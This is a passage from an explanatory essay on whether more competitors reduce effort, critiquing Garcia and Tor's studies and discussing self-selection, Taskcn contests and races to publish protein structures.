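| Short reasoning test | 1,383 students in 22 sessions | Number in the session | None | Correlation with scores −0.56, or −0.48 controlling for gender |
| Timed quiz | 74 students | 10 or 100 | $5 for the fastest 20% | 29 seconds with 10, 33 with 100 |
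| Imagined 5 km race | 47 students | 50 or 500 | $1,000 for the top 10% | Intended effort 5.4 with 50, 4.9 with 500 (scale of 1 to 7) |
| Imagined job interview | 54 students, and 48 others asked about comparison | 10 to 100 | Offers to 20% | Competitive feelings fell from 4.4 to 3.2 (scale of 1 to 6) |
| Imagined contest to add Facebook friends | 50 students | 10 or 10,000 | $100 for the top 20% | Motivation 4.1 with 10, 2.0 with 10,000 (scale of 1 to 7) |

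The test scores provide the weakest evidence. Students who take the SAT compete for college places with people all over the country, not just those in their own test centre. Garcia and Tor point out that large centres spread students across many classrooms, which makes distraction a less likely explanation. But students in separate classrooms may not notice how many others are at the centre. States with crowded centres may also differ from other states in ways that the control variables miss, and nobody randomly varied the size of the sessions for the reasoning test.

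Of the five studies, only the quiz measured behaviour under random assignment. Students who believed they had more competitors took about 15% longer, or roughly half a standard deviation. The quiz was easy, the sample was small, and the result was barely statistically significant. In the last three studies, participants imagined a contest and reported how they would feel, so their answers measure intentions rather than effort.

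The contests in the last four studies all rewarded a fixed percentage of competitors, so they weren't winner-take-all. This was meant to keep the chance of success constant, but Fang and colleagues showed that it doesn't keep the incentive constant if costs are convex. Suppose identical contestants compete without luck, effort x costs x² and each prize is worth 1. Mean effort is 0.30 with ten contestants and two prizes, but 0.23 with a hundred contestants and twenty prizes, although the chance of winning is 20% in both cases. So a fall in effort in a larger field with percentage prizes isn't by itself evidence of a psychological effect.

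When abilities differ, a contestant's chance of winning can change with the size of the field even if the share of winners stays the same. Boudreau and colleagues cite a statistical model by Mukherjee and Hogarth (2010) in which this chance depends on the contestant's relative ability and on the numbers of rivals and rewards. If a contest rewards the fastest 20%, a student who is faster than 70% of the population wins about 20% of the time in a field of ten, where two or more of the other nine are usually faster, but only 1% of the time in a field of a hundred. For a student faster than 90% of the population, the chance rises from 77% to over 99%. Both students have less reason to hurry in the larger field, because the slower one is very unlikely to win and the faster one is almost certain to.

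Garcia and Tor have some evidence for social comparison itself. In the imagined race, the effect was larger among people who scored high on a questionnaire about comparing themselves with others. In the Facebook study, participants' inclination to compare themselves statistically accounted for much of the difference in motivation, but participants also thought it would be easier to win against ten people than against 10,000. Social comparison may well add to the discouragement, but these studies don't cleanly separate it from ordinary incentives.

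### When contestants choose their rivals

In most real contests, people choose where to compete, so the number of contestants may depend on the same things as their effort. A larger prize attracts more entrants and makes each of them work harder. A researcher who compares contests with different prizes could therefore find that effort rises with the number of contestants, even if each additional rival discourages the others.

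People who choose to enter a contest also differ from people assigned to compete. Boosey and colleagues describe an experiment by Eriksson, Teyssier and Villeval (2009), in which people who chose a tournament over payment per unit of output worked harder on average, and varied less in their effort, than people who had to compete. Less cautious people were more likely to choose the tournament. Estimates from assigned groups may therefore not apply to contests with voluntary entry.

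A strong rival can deter other good contestants from entering. On Taskcn, a Chinese platform for paid tasks, Liu and co-authors (2014) found that when an early submission was of high quality, fewer able contestants entered afterward and the overall quality of submissions fell. A simple comparison of large and small contests would miss this effect because it includes only those who entered.

In scientific research, a result can arrive sooner but be worse. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biology, where researchers compete to be first to publish the three-dimensional structure of a protein. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, provides objective measures of each structure's quality. Projects that looked more promising beforehand attracted more competition, and scientists completed them faster but to a lower standard.

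Hill and Stein didn't randomly vary the number of competing teams, and promising proteins might be harder to study well. But the pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs put less emphasis on publishing first, and difficulty alone should have affected their work just as much. The study measures the speed and quality of research, not the scientists' effort, and whether competition improved the winning performance depends on whether speed or quality counts. A biologist who needs only a rough structure benefits from having it sooner, but a chemist who needs precise atomic positions to design a drug may have to wait for someone to repeat the work.
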